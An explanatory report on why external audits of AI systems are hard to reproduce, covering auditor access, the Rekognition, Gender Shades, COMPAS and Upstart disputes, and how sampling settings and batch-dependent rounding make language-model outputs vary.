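# Reproducibility disputes between external AI auditors and model developers

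## What an external audit claims and what a failed reproduction can mean

In an external audit, a person or organization outside the developer tests an AI system. The developer is the company that trains the model and usually also runs it as a service. The auditor reports that the system did something harmful or biased, or that it performed worse than the developer advertised. Developers often rerun the test before responding and sometimes get a different result. If the auditor stands by the finding, the two sides have a reproducibility dispute. A dispute can also arise when a developer publishes a reassuring result that outsiders cannot reproduce.

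University researchers, journalists, nonprofits, consultancies and government institutes all do this work, and many of them call themselves evaluators. The word "audit" has no settled meaning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies it to structured evaluations that look for risks and measure a system against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous checks based on deep access to a company's non-public information, and concludes that nobody yet audits the most capable systems in that sense. This report uses the looser meaning because a finding from someone with no special access can start a dispute as easily as any other.

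### What the auditor can see

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of auditor access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the intermediate values it computes as it processes a text, and can train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between, and may consist of the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For higher levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues would add interviews with staff and records of how the company made its decisions.

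The same paper found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. This weakens their findings in ways that matter when somebody tries to check them. A public model's safeguards can hide what it is able to do, and limits on the number of requests may leave an auditor with too few runs for a statistically sound result (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Auditors who get access before release are short of time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week. The developer may also keep changing the model during the test, so that the released version differs from the one the auditor saw.

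In autumn 2026 some developers began giving auditors more access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) extended similar access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups for a pilot. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Another, Transluce, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;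 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

Deeper access lets an auditor see more, but it can make the result harder for others to check. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The public cannot query these models, so in practice a rerun needs the developer's consent. Developers can also limit what an auditor publishes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.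 Apollo Research negotiated a comparable right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

### From prompt to answer

A hosted model includes more than its weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a service whose configuration is assembled at the time of each request, so two people who use the same model name may reach different configurations. To see where this can happen, suppose an auditor's script asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a child of a certain weight.

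The script sends its question through the API, the interface programs use to reach a model. It also sends settings and a model identifier, the name of the model the auditor wants. The identifier may be an alias, which the developer can point to a newer model at any time, or it may name a snapshot, a dated version meant to stay fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis found signs of change behind snapshots as well. Routing software then chooses the machines and configuration that will serve the request. The choice can depend on the user's region, the account type, or whether the developer has placed the user in a trial of a new version.

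Before the model reads the question, the service may add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. It may also add documents from a search, and a filter may inspect the question and block it. The model then writes the answer one word at a time, computing probabilities for the next word and picking one. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. Another filter may then inspect the answer and withhold it. The auditor sees only the final text. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who can only send queries cannot study the filters separately from the model. A refusal could have come from either.

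Compared with the API, the consumer app or website may use a different system prompt, extra tools and settings that the user cannot choose. An audit of the API is therefore weak evidence about the app or website, and vice versa.

Everything on this path besides the weights makes up the set-up. In principle, two parties can confirm that they hold the same weights by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. But the developer of a closed model keeps the file, so an outside auditor cannot compute the hash, and even a match would leave the system prompt, the filters and the settings unknown. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an auditor can run the whole path and record it.

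### Reproducing and replicating

Reproducing a finding means getting the same result by running the same test on the same system. Replicating it means reaching the same conclusion with a new test, new data or a different set-up. If a developer runs an in-house safety test, gets a good score and announces that the auditor's finding did not hold up, it has attempted a replication, and the auditor's test might still give the original result every time.

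Official definitions of reproducibility and replicability vary. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent computational results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each gather their own data. The ACM, a professional society for computing, calls a result reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same experimental set-up, and replicated when a different team obtains it with a different set-up. It used the two words the other way round until 2020, when *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced the swap, so a computing paper from 2019 may say "replicated" where a later one says "reproduced". The two bodies' definitions still differ slightly. Someone who runs the auditor's code on freshly written prompts has replicated by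 the National Academies' definition, but this doesn't clearly fit either ACM term, because the ACM's wording requires either the original team's materials or completely independent ones.

It is also unclear how close two results must be to count as the same. The National Academies expect near bit-for-bit agreement in many computational reproductions, but this is seldom possible with hosted language models. The ACM asks for a measurement "with stated precision" over multiple trials, which suits these models better. If an auditor found a failure rate of 3% and the developer finds 3.4%, the developer has reproduced the finding for most purposes, even if no two answers match word for word.

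A result can be reproduced and still be wrong. If the auditor's grading script contains a mistake, a developer who runs the same script will get the same wrong number. Finding the mistake takes a replication that uses a different grading method. A bare report of agreement is therefore not much more informative than a bare report of disagreement. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation is useful, but it does not specify which internal tests OpenAI meant or how similar they were to METR's.

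### Three kinds of finding

How much a failed reproduction counts depends on what the auditor claimed in the first place.

An audit may claim only that something happened once. For example, an auditor might report that a model wrote working attack code, and provide the transcript as evidence. Even a thousand further runs without attack code would not rebut this claim. They would suggest only that such output is rare, or has become rare. To rebut the claim, the developer has to show that the transcript is false or incomplete, that the answer came from another system (such as a modified copy that a third-party host runs under the same name), or that the code does not work. A developer with complete server logs could also show that no such request ever arrived.

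The claim "this happens at rate *p*" means little unless the auditor specifies which prompts were used, in what set-up, on which dates, and what counted as a failure. A developer can rebut it by finding an error in the auditor's counting, or by rerunning the same test on the same system enough times to show a difference in rates larger than chance would explain. A handful of clean answers is not enough. A developer may also object that real users rarely write such prompts. That may well be true, but it concerns the importance of the rate rather than its accuracy.

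An audit may claim that one system is worse than another, or worse than some limit. A finding that one system is worse than another can hold even if the absolute numbers are wrong, for instance if a strict grading rule inflated both failure rates about equally. But if the auditor gave one system more computing time or a better prompt, the comparison is unfair even if both rates reproduce perfectly. To rebut such a finding well, the developer should run both systems under matching conditions and show that the gap disappears or reverses. For a fixed limit, such as a legal threshold, the developer can show that the rate falls below it, or that the auditor measured something other than what the limit refers to.

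Findings in the developer's favour need the same care. Brundage and colleagues illustrate the lowest of their four levels of assurance with the sample conclusion that a three-week evaluation through the API found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. If another team gets such assistance in the fourth week, that conclusion remains true as written. But many readers, and perhaps the developer's press office, will have taken it to mean that the system cannot provide such assistance, and the new result refutes that stronger claim.

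### Five explanations for one sentence

In an invented example using the earlier painkiller question, the auditor asks it 200 times and reports a dangerous dose in 6 answers, a rate of 3%. The developer asks it 50 times, sees no dangerous dose, and writes, "We could not reproduce it." Any of the following could explain that statement.

- The auditor erred. In those six answers the model gave the total for a whole day, and the grading script compared it with the limit for a single dose.
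- The developer erred. Its engineers copied the question without the line that gives the child's weight, so the model asked for the weight and never named a dose.
- Chance decided it. If the true rate is 3%, the probability of 50 clean answers in a row is 0.97 to the power of 50, or about 22%, with no mistake on either side.
- The system changed. Between the two tests the developer pointed the alias to a newer model, or added a filter for questions about medicines.
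- The set-up differed. The auditor used the app, where a system prompt demands short answers; the developer used the API, where the model worked through the arithmetic first.

The developer's sentence is true in all of these cases, but the cases call for very different responses. An error by the auditor invalidates the finding, but chance or an error by the developer does not affect it. If the set-up differed, both results may be correct, and the two sides should discuss which set-up parents actually use.

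The most awkward case is when the system has changed since the audit. Ristea and Mavroudis split a claim about a hosted system into two parts: that some configuration showed the behaviour, and that people who use the same name later will reach that configuration. They call the claim unbound when no later party can recover the tested configuration from the name. An unbound claim may be right about the system the auditor tested, but nobody can now check it, and failing to find the behaviour in today's system is no evidence that the auditor was wrong.

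Several of these explanations can hold at once, such as a grading mistake in two of the six answers and a filter added since the audit. The National Academies note that, in science generally, finding out why a result does not replicate takes further investigation, time and money, and that the outcome may be a matter of degree rather than a pass or a fail. In the painkiller case, the investigation would start with the six transcripts and the exact text the developer sent. It would then need more runs, in both the app and the API, and a dated list of changes to the service. The auditor holds the transcripts and the developer holds the list of changes, and either may have reasons not to share what it has.

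## Disputes over face analysis, risk scores and lending

In 2018 and 2019 Amazon rejected two outside audits of Rekognition, its service for analysing and matching faces. The two sides disagreed about which version the auditors had tested, what settings they had used and who could see the test photographs. Some of Amazon's objections were sound, but its own counter-tests had similar gaps.

### The ACLU test and the confidence threshold

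*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the first audit, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organization. In a test that cost $12.33, the ACLU loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs into a Rekognition database and searched it with public photographs of all 535 members of Congress, using Amazon's default matching settings. The software matched 28 members to photographs of other people.

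People of colour made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. The software falsely matched 11 of about 107 members of colour (10%) and 17 of about 428 white members (4%). If ethnicity made no difference, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that 11 or more of the 28 false matches would be people of colour. Gizmodo mistakenly reported non-white members' share of the false matches, 39%, as their error rate.

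Amazon's reply was about the confidence threshold. Rekognition scores each possible match from 0 to 100 for similarity and discards those below a threshold, which is 80 by default. On the day the ACLU published, an Amazon spokesperson said that 80% was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A day later Matt Wood, a senior AI manager at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommended 99%. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* pointed out that in June 2017 Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had published instructions for searching arrest photographs with the threshold at 85%.

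Amazon also reran the search at the 99% threshold against a larger set of faces and found no misidentifications. This is good evidence that a strict threshold removes false matches, but it doesn't rebut the ACLU's finding, which was about the default settings. Amazon never denied that those settings produced the 28 matches. A strict threshold also discards some correct matches, and a count of false matches doesn't show how many. A slide from the Washington County office, described by Gizmodo, shows a correct identification with a score of 96.03%, which investigators would not have seen at a 99% threshold.

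Wood also said that the ACLU had not published its data or its full method, and that a database of arrest photographs might be skewed in a way that affected the results. The ACLU had asked an independent expert to verify its results, but Amazon still had no way to rerun the search on the same photographs. The point about skew is weaker because police search arrest photographs too, so any resulting distortion would also affect real searches.

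Whether the threshold objection matters in practice depends on how police use the software. The Washington County office was the only police client that Amazon had acknowledged at the time, and its spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." Amazon then said that police who ignored the 99% recommendation were not using the service irresponsibly. The office used Rekognition to find the most likely matches among roughly 350,000 mugshots, and it said in its defence that a person always makes the final decision. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) quotes an analyst there, Chris Adzima, who argued that any bias in the software therefore did not carry over into police action.

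The ACLU's test had no human reviewer, so it could not show how often an officer would act on a false match. But Adzima offered no measurements either. No rule required US police to report how well such systems worked in the field, as the researcher Joy Buolamwini told Congress in written testimony (Buolamwini (2019), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*).

### The gender classification audit

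In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, classified faces as male or female. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test to see whether naming the companies had led them to improve. They added Amazon and Kairos, a small US company, for comparison.

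The test photographs came from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Buolamwini and Gebru had built it because existing collections contained mostly lighter-skinned faces and, in many cases, mostly men. They used a scale from dermatology to sort the portraits into lighter and darker skin. The auditors sent each portrait to each company's API and compared the gender it returned with the correct label. They excluded faces that a system failed to detect from its error rates.

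The follow-up test took place on 21 August 2018. All five systems did worst on darker-skinned women.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon's system misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women in the benchmark and none of the lighter-skinned men. Its overall error rate was 8.66%, which shows how an overall figure can hide a very high error rate in one group. The benchmark has about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 31.4% rate represents about 85 errors and has a margin of sampling error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. Chance cannot explain the gap between the two groups.

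In June 2018, Buolamwini sent preliminary results to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, and asked the company to stop supplying the technology to police. She said she got no answer and that the system had not improved when she and Raji retested it a couple of months later, according to *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*, a New York Times report republished by SBS. After the study was published, Wood wrote that the researchers had not acknowledged or accepted Amazon's "direct offers" to discuss the results and collaborate on them. Wood gave no dates for these offers, so it is unclear whether the two accounts conflict.

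### Amazon's objections and the answers to them

Wood replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the paper was misleading and that Amazon had "not been able to reproduce the results". His main objection was that the auditors had tested the wrong function, facial analysis instead of facial recognition. Facial analysis estimates attributes such as gender or whether the person is smiling. Facial recognition, which police use to find suspects, looks for other pictures of the same person. Wood wrote that the two differ completely in their technology and training data. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, took the same view in its *Note to Press* (2019) and accused most of the press of confusing the two functions.

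The paper was open to this objection because it described its subject as "commercial facial recognition products". In April 2019, 26 researchers answered Amazon in an open letter, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. They argued that recognition can be seen as one kind of analysis, and that bias in one system is a reason to worry about the other (Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*). Buolamwini added that police can use gender to narrow a search, and that a system that fails to detect a darker-skinned face will fail at both analysis and recognition (Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*).

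Amazon was right that a 31% error rate in guessing gender is not an estimate of how often the software would match a woman to the wrong suspect. But Amazon also sold the gender classifier, and the audit measured that product directly.

Wood also objected that the auditors had used an outdated version. Amazon had made what Wood called "a significant set of improvements" in November 2018, between the test and its publication. Buolamwini replied that customers sometimes use older versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one, which only Amazon could answer. The objection is a fair reason not to assume that the 31% still applied in January 2019, but it does not invalidate the August result. Running both versions on the same portraits would have shown how much the update had changed, but Amazon published no such comparison.

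Wood complained that the paper did not give the confidence levels used. *Gender Shades* had taken whichever of the two labels the system scored higher, with no minimum score. The complaint was reasonable, because results broken down by confidence would have been more informative. However, the 99% figure Wood cited was Amazon's advice to police for matching faces, not for classifying gender, and Wood gave no threshold for Amazon's own gender test either. Buolamwini replied that a system can be confident and wrong, and that many users keep the default settings.

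Amazon also accused its critics of withholding their data and test parameters. The open letter said that researchers could get the benchmark under licence from the *Gender Shades* website, and that IBM and Microsoft, which could not accept the licence, had obtained comparable results by following the paper's instructions for building a similar set. But between the two audits, Buolamwini and colleagues had not given the benchmark to the public or to any company. Withholding test data from developers prevents them from tuning a product to the test, but also from checking the result. A later section, "Evidence escrow and the preservation of evidence", discusses ways to ease that conflict.

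Amazon's strongest evidence was its own test, in which the new version classified the gender of more than 12,000 faces from six ethnic groups, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each. Amazon found "no significant difference in accuracy" between the groups. With 2,000 faces in each group, the test would normally detect a difference of even two percentage points, and a gap as large as the auditors' would be obvious.

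Amazon compared groups such as South Asian and Hispanic, each of which includes people with a wide range of skin tones, whereas the auditors had sorted faces by skin tone itself. A system could do badly on the darkest faces in several of Amazon's groups and still have similar averages for all of them. Amazon released neither the photographs nor the error rates, so nobody outside the company could regroup the results and check. Amazon also reported a second test, in which it matched photographs from parliamentary websites against a million other faces. It found no false matches at the 99% threshold, but the test did not involve gender classification, which the audit had examined.

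Judging by its published evidence, Amazon therefore based its statement that it could not reproduce the results on tests of a different version, with different photographs and different groups. In the terms used earlier, this was an attempted replication, and its failure left open whether repeating the August test would have given the same result.

### What NIST could settle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was a possible referee, since developers submit software to it and it runs that software on photographs it controls. Wood argued that Amazon could not submit Rekognition because it combines several models with storage and search systems, and nobody can download it for testing outside AWS. The post originally said that NIST's test suited only "a simple computer vision model", according to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*.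 Amazon revised the passage on 1 February 2019 and said it would welcome work with NIST on better tests.

In December 2019, NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of 189 algorithms, most of which performed differently across demographic groups. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong*, which defended the technology, emphasized that the most accurate algorithms showed "vanishingly small differences" between groups. Both readings fit the data because the algorithms varied so much.

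The study found that matching software often had demographic problems of its own, which weakened Amazon's suggestion that concerns about gender classifiers had no bearing on recognition. But because results varied between algorithms and Amazon had not submitted one, nobody could infer Rekognition's performance from the average. The study also could not settle the dispute over the August audit, because it tested matching and not gender classification.

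In June 2020, during the protests after the killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year. Amazon had still not published a test of the version that Raji and Buolamwini used.

### Developers that reran the test

IBM and Microsoft had faced similar findings a year earlier. In December 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru sent each company in *Gender Shades* a copy of the paper with the company names removed, about seven weeks before the results became public. Ruchir Puri, the chief scientist of IBM Research, told the Associated Press that IBM replied "pretty much right away". IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, and Microsoft after 189 days. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft said it had widened its training data and cut error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. The August 2018 audit found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned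 women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, which broadly supports that claim.

IBM's figures agreed less well. The company built its own version of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, a tenth of the original figure. Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. The auditors looked into the difference and found that IBM had counted only answers given with at least 99% confidence, while their own audit had counted every answer.

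Suppose a system gives confident answers for 80 women and gets 3 wrong, then gives low-confidence answers for another 20 and gets 14 wrong. Its error rate is just under 4% if only the confident answers are counted and 17% if all of them are. Both figures are correct, but a customer would need to know that the first leaves out a fifth of the women. IBM also used different photographs from the auditors, so the threshold may not account for the whole gap.

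The improvement on the auditors' benchmark was real, even by their stricter count. It may not carry over fully to other photographs, because a company that knows how a benchmark was built can train its system to do well on it. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged this possibility.

The developer of a health-risk algorithm confirmed researchers' finding of racial bias in its product. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied software that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers had patients' records as well as their scores, so they could compare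 predicted risk with actual illness.

The researchers sent their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million insured patients. It also found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients, an excess of 48,772. The researchers and the company then tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%. Because the company used new data, it had replicated the finding. The replication confirmed the link between scores and illness, but did not show how many patients had missed out on care, which also depended on how each hospital used the scores.

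### Shared data and no agreed measure

In the dispute over COMPAS, both sides had the data from the start. COMPAS is a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It checked who had been charged with a new crime within two years, and published its data and code. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, analysed the same data and rejected ProPublica's conclusion that the score was biased against Black defendants.

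ProPublica and Northpointe analyzed different groups of defendants. ProPublica looked at defendants who did not reoffend and found that 45% of the Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Northpointe looked at defendants who had received a medium or high score. Of these, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the score indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

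The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why both results can hold at once. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *V* the share of high scorers who reoffend, and *M* the share of reoffenders who got a low score. The false positive rate *F*, which is the share of non-reoffenders who got a high score, then follows from the other three:

*F* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*) / *V* × (1 − *M*)

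In the Broward data, 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants reoffended (*p*), and the score rated 28% and 48% of those reoffenders as low risk (*M*). With Northpointe's values for *V*, the share of defendants rated high risk who reoffended, the formula gives ProPublica's figures for *F*, the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, which were 45% and 23%. More generally, if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot give them the same *V*, the same *M* and the same *F*. Another rerun would not have settled the dispute, because the courts or the public had to decide which kind of error mattered more.

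A dispute about lending began with less data but ended similarly. Upstart, a US company whose software helps lenders set loan terms, considers applicants' education. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, requested quotes for invented applicants who differed only in the college they had attended. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University.

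Upstart disputed the conclusion and pointed to results for its applicants as a whole. It had reported to the federal consumer finance regulator that its model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional one, at interest rates that were 16% lower on average. The two results were compatible because the group had measured the effect of changing only the college, for a few profiles, while Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional application and credit-file data. A model can be better than that alternative for most people and still charge Howard graduates more. An outsider needed Upstart's records to find out how Black applicants fared overall.

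In December 2020 the two sides and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor. Upstart had meanwhile changed how the model grouped colleges, so the monitor could not just repeat the original test. Using real applications, it found that the model approved Black applicants at a markedly lower rate than white applicants, and it looked for alternative models that would narrow the gap. The monitor's access had settled the size of the gap, but when it published its final report in 2024, it and Upstart still disagreed about whether such a model was a workable replacement if it predicted repayment somewhat less accurately. No one had agreed beforehand how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow the gap.

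To resolve the Rekognition dispute, someone needed to run the August and November versions on the same portraits and report the confidence scores. Amazon was best placed to do this. To check the test on members of Congress, others needed the arrest photographs, which the ACLU held. IBM and its auditors could explain most of their disagreement once they knew the threshold. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute needed to agree on a measure of fairness. Upstart's critics first lacked the applicants' records and later lacked a shared rule for weighing accuracy against the gap in approvals.

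## Why the same prompt can give different answers

Amazon and its critics could expect a given version of Rekognition to score the same photograph the same way each time, but people who test language models usually can't expect the same prompt to give the same answer. Much of the variation comes from a random draw that is part of the software's design, and some comes from rounding errors in the arithmetic, which remain even without the random draw.

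### Choosing the next token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

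The exponential function makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens *j* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out.

Suppose the chatbot from the painkiller example has written "Give the child" and the next token is the number of milligrams. For simplicity, assume only three tokens are possible: 240, the right dose; 200, which is a little low; and 2400, which is ten times too much.

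| Next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | at *T* = 1 | at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 4.0 | 88.0% | 71.0% | 55.3% |
| 200 | 3.0 | 11.9% | 26.1% | 33.5% |
| 2400 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 11.2% |

The model and the question are the same in all three columns, but the dangerous answer is almost 80 times as likely at a temperature of 2 as at 0.5. An auditor who tests at 1 and a developer who tests at 0.5 can therefore report very different failure rates and both be correct.

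Other settings can prevent the failure entirely. One of them, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a chosen level. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p level of 95%, the software would keep 240 and 200, which have a combined probability of 97.1%, and would never write 2400.

The software picks a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a draw below 0.710 gives 240, a draw from 0.710 to 0.971 gives 200, and a higher draw gives 2400.

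### What a seed fixes

The draws look random, but they come from an algorithm that computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal use this to show that sampled text can be perfectly reproducible. If two copies of a model have the same weights, input, settings and seed, and their arithmetic agrees exactly, they compute the same probabilities for the first token. They also use the same draw, so they pick the same token. Their inputs for the second token are then identical too, and so on to the end of the text. The paper includes a script for trying this with two copies of GPT-2, a small open model.

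The same seed can give a different answer if the probabilities change. Suppose the probability of 240 is 71% and the draw is 0.705, so the chatbot writes 240. If the developer then adjusts the model slightly and the probability of 240 falls to 70%, the same draw makes the chatbot write 200. A new system prompt could have the same effect.

One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model adds each token to its input before computing the next set of scores. For example, a chatbot that has written 200 as a dose may go on to justify a cautious dose. The consequences can be greater with an agent, a system that carries out actions as well as writing text. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a customer service agent handles a disputed refund, and a difference of a few tokens decides whether it looks up the order or passes the case to a human, so the two runs then work with different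 information. Fixing the seed also doesn't prevent changes in the databases and websites that an agent consults, which may be different by the time someone repeats the test.

### Temperature 0 and the order of addition

The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it does not work at a temperature of 0. Software that accepts this setting usually takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. A temperature of 0 therefore seems the obvious choice for an audit that others are meant to reproduce.

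But a test at temperature 0 may miss the behaviour in dispute. In the painkiller example the chatbot would answer 240 every time. A developer that reran the auditor's question at temperature 0 could truthfully report no dangerous doses in 10,000 answers, while customers using the product at a temperature of 1 saw one in about every 35. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to deterministic inference in general on similar grounds, arguing that it hides the spread of a model's behaviour. (Inference means running a trained model, and it is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output.)

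Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds its terms. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits:

- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1234, which the computer rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 again gives 1234, so the result is 1230.
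- 1230 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1230 gives 1238, which the computer rounds to 1240.

Real computers keep more digits, but each of a model's scores depends on a very large number of additions. The resulting small differences usually don't matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can reverse their order.

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that parallel processing on graphics processors (GPUs), which run most models, is mostly not why language models give different answers to the same prompt. Many engineers had blamed it because a GPU has many cores working at once, and if it added up their results as they came in, the order would vary from run to run. But the paper points out that the operations a model uses to produce text normally add in a fixed order. Horace He and colleagues at the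 company multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

To save time, a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. The rounding in an auditor's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The type of chip and the software version also affect the rounding, so a developer can get a different answer from the auditor's even on an idle machine.

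Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

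Both statements are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Comparing the texts character by character would have shown frequent failures to reproduce, but checking only the birthplace would have shown none at this point. The experiment used one prompt and one model, so 80 can't be taken as typical. It shows that two honest testers can get different texts from identical weights with the randomness switched off.

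The company then rewrote the three kinds of operation that caused the problem so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With this "batch-invariant" software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60% longer than the standard software, although the company had not put much effort into optimizing it.

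Other developers have built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a different approach, LLM-42, which generates text in the usual way, checks it, and redoes any part that fails the check. It runs the check only for requests that need determinism, so the extra computation depends on how many there are. A developer could use such a system to give auditors repeatable answers without slowing down service for its other customers.

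### What commercial APIs promise

In late 2026, commercial developers promise much less than this. OpenAI's reference page for its older chat interface, *Create chat completion*, still lists a seed setting but marks it as deprecated, meaning that OpenAI discourages its use and may remove it. With a seed, the system makes a "best effort" to give repeated requests the same result, but OpenAI does not guarantee it. OpenAI has also deprecated the fingerprint field meant to help users notice changes in the service, which the next section covers. OpenAI's newer interface, Responses, has no seed setting, according to a user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*.

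When OpenAI introduced the seed setting in 2023, it wrote that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud service, says in its documentation that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match, and that longer answers tend to vary more. Google also offers a seed on a best-effort basis, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that identical output isn't guaranteed.

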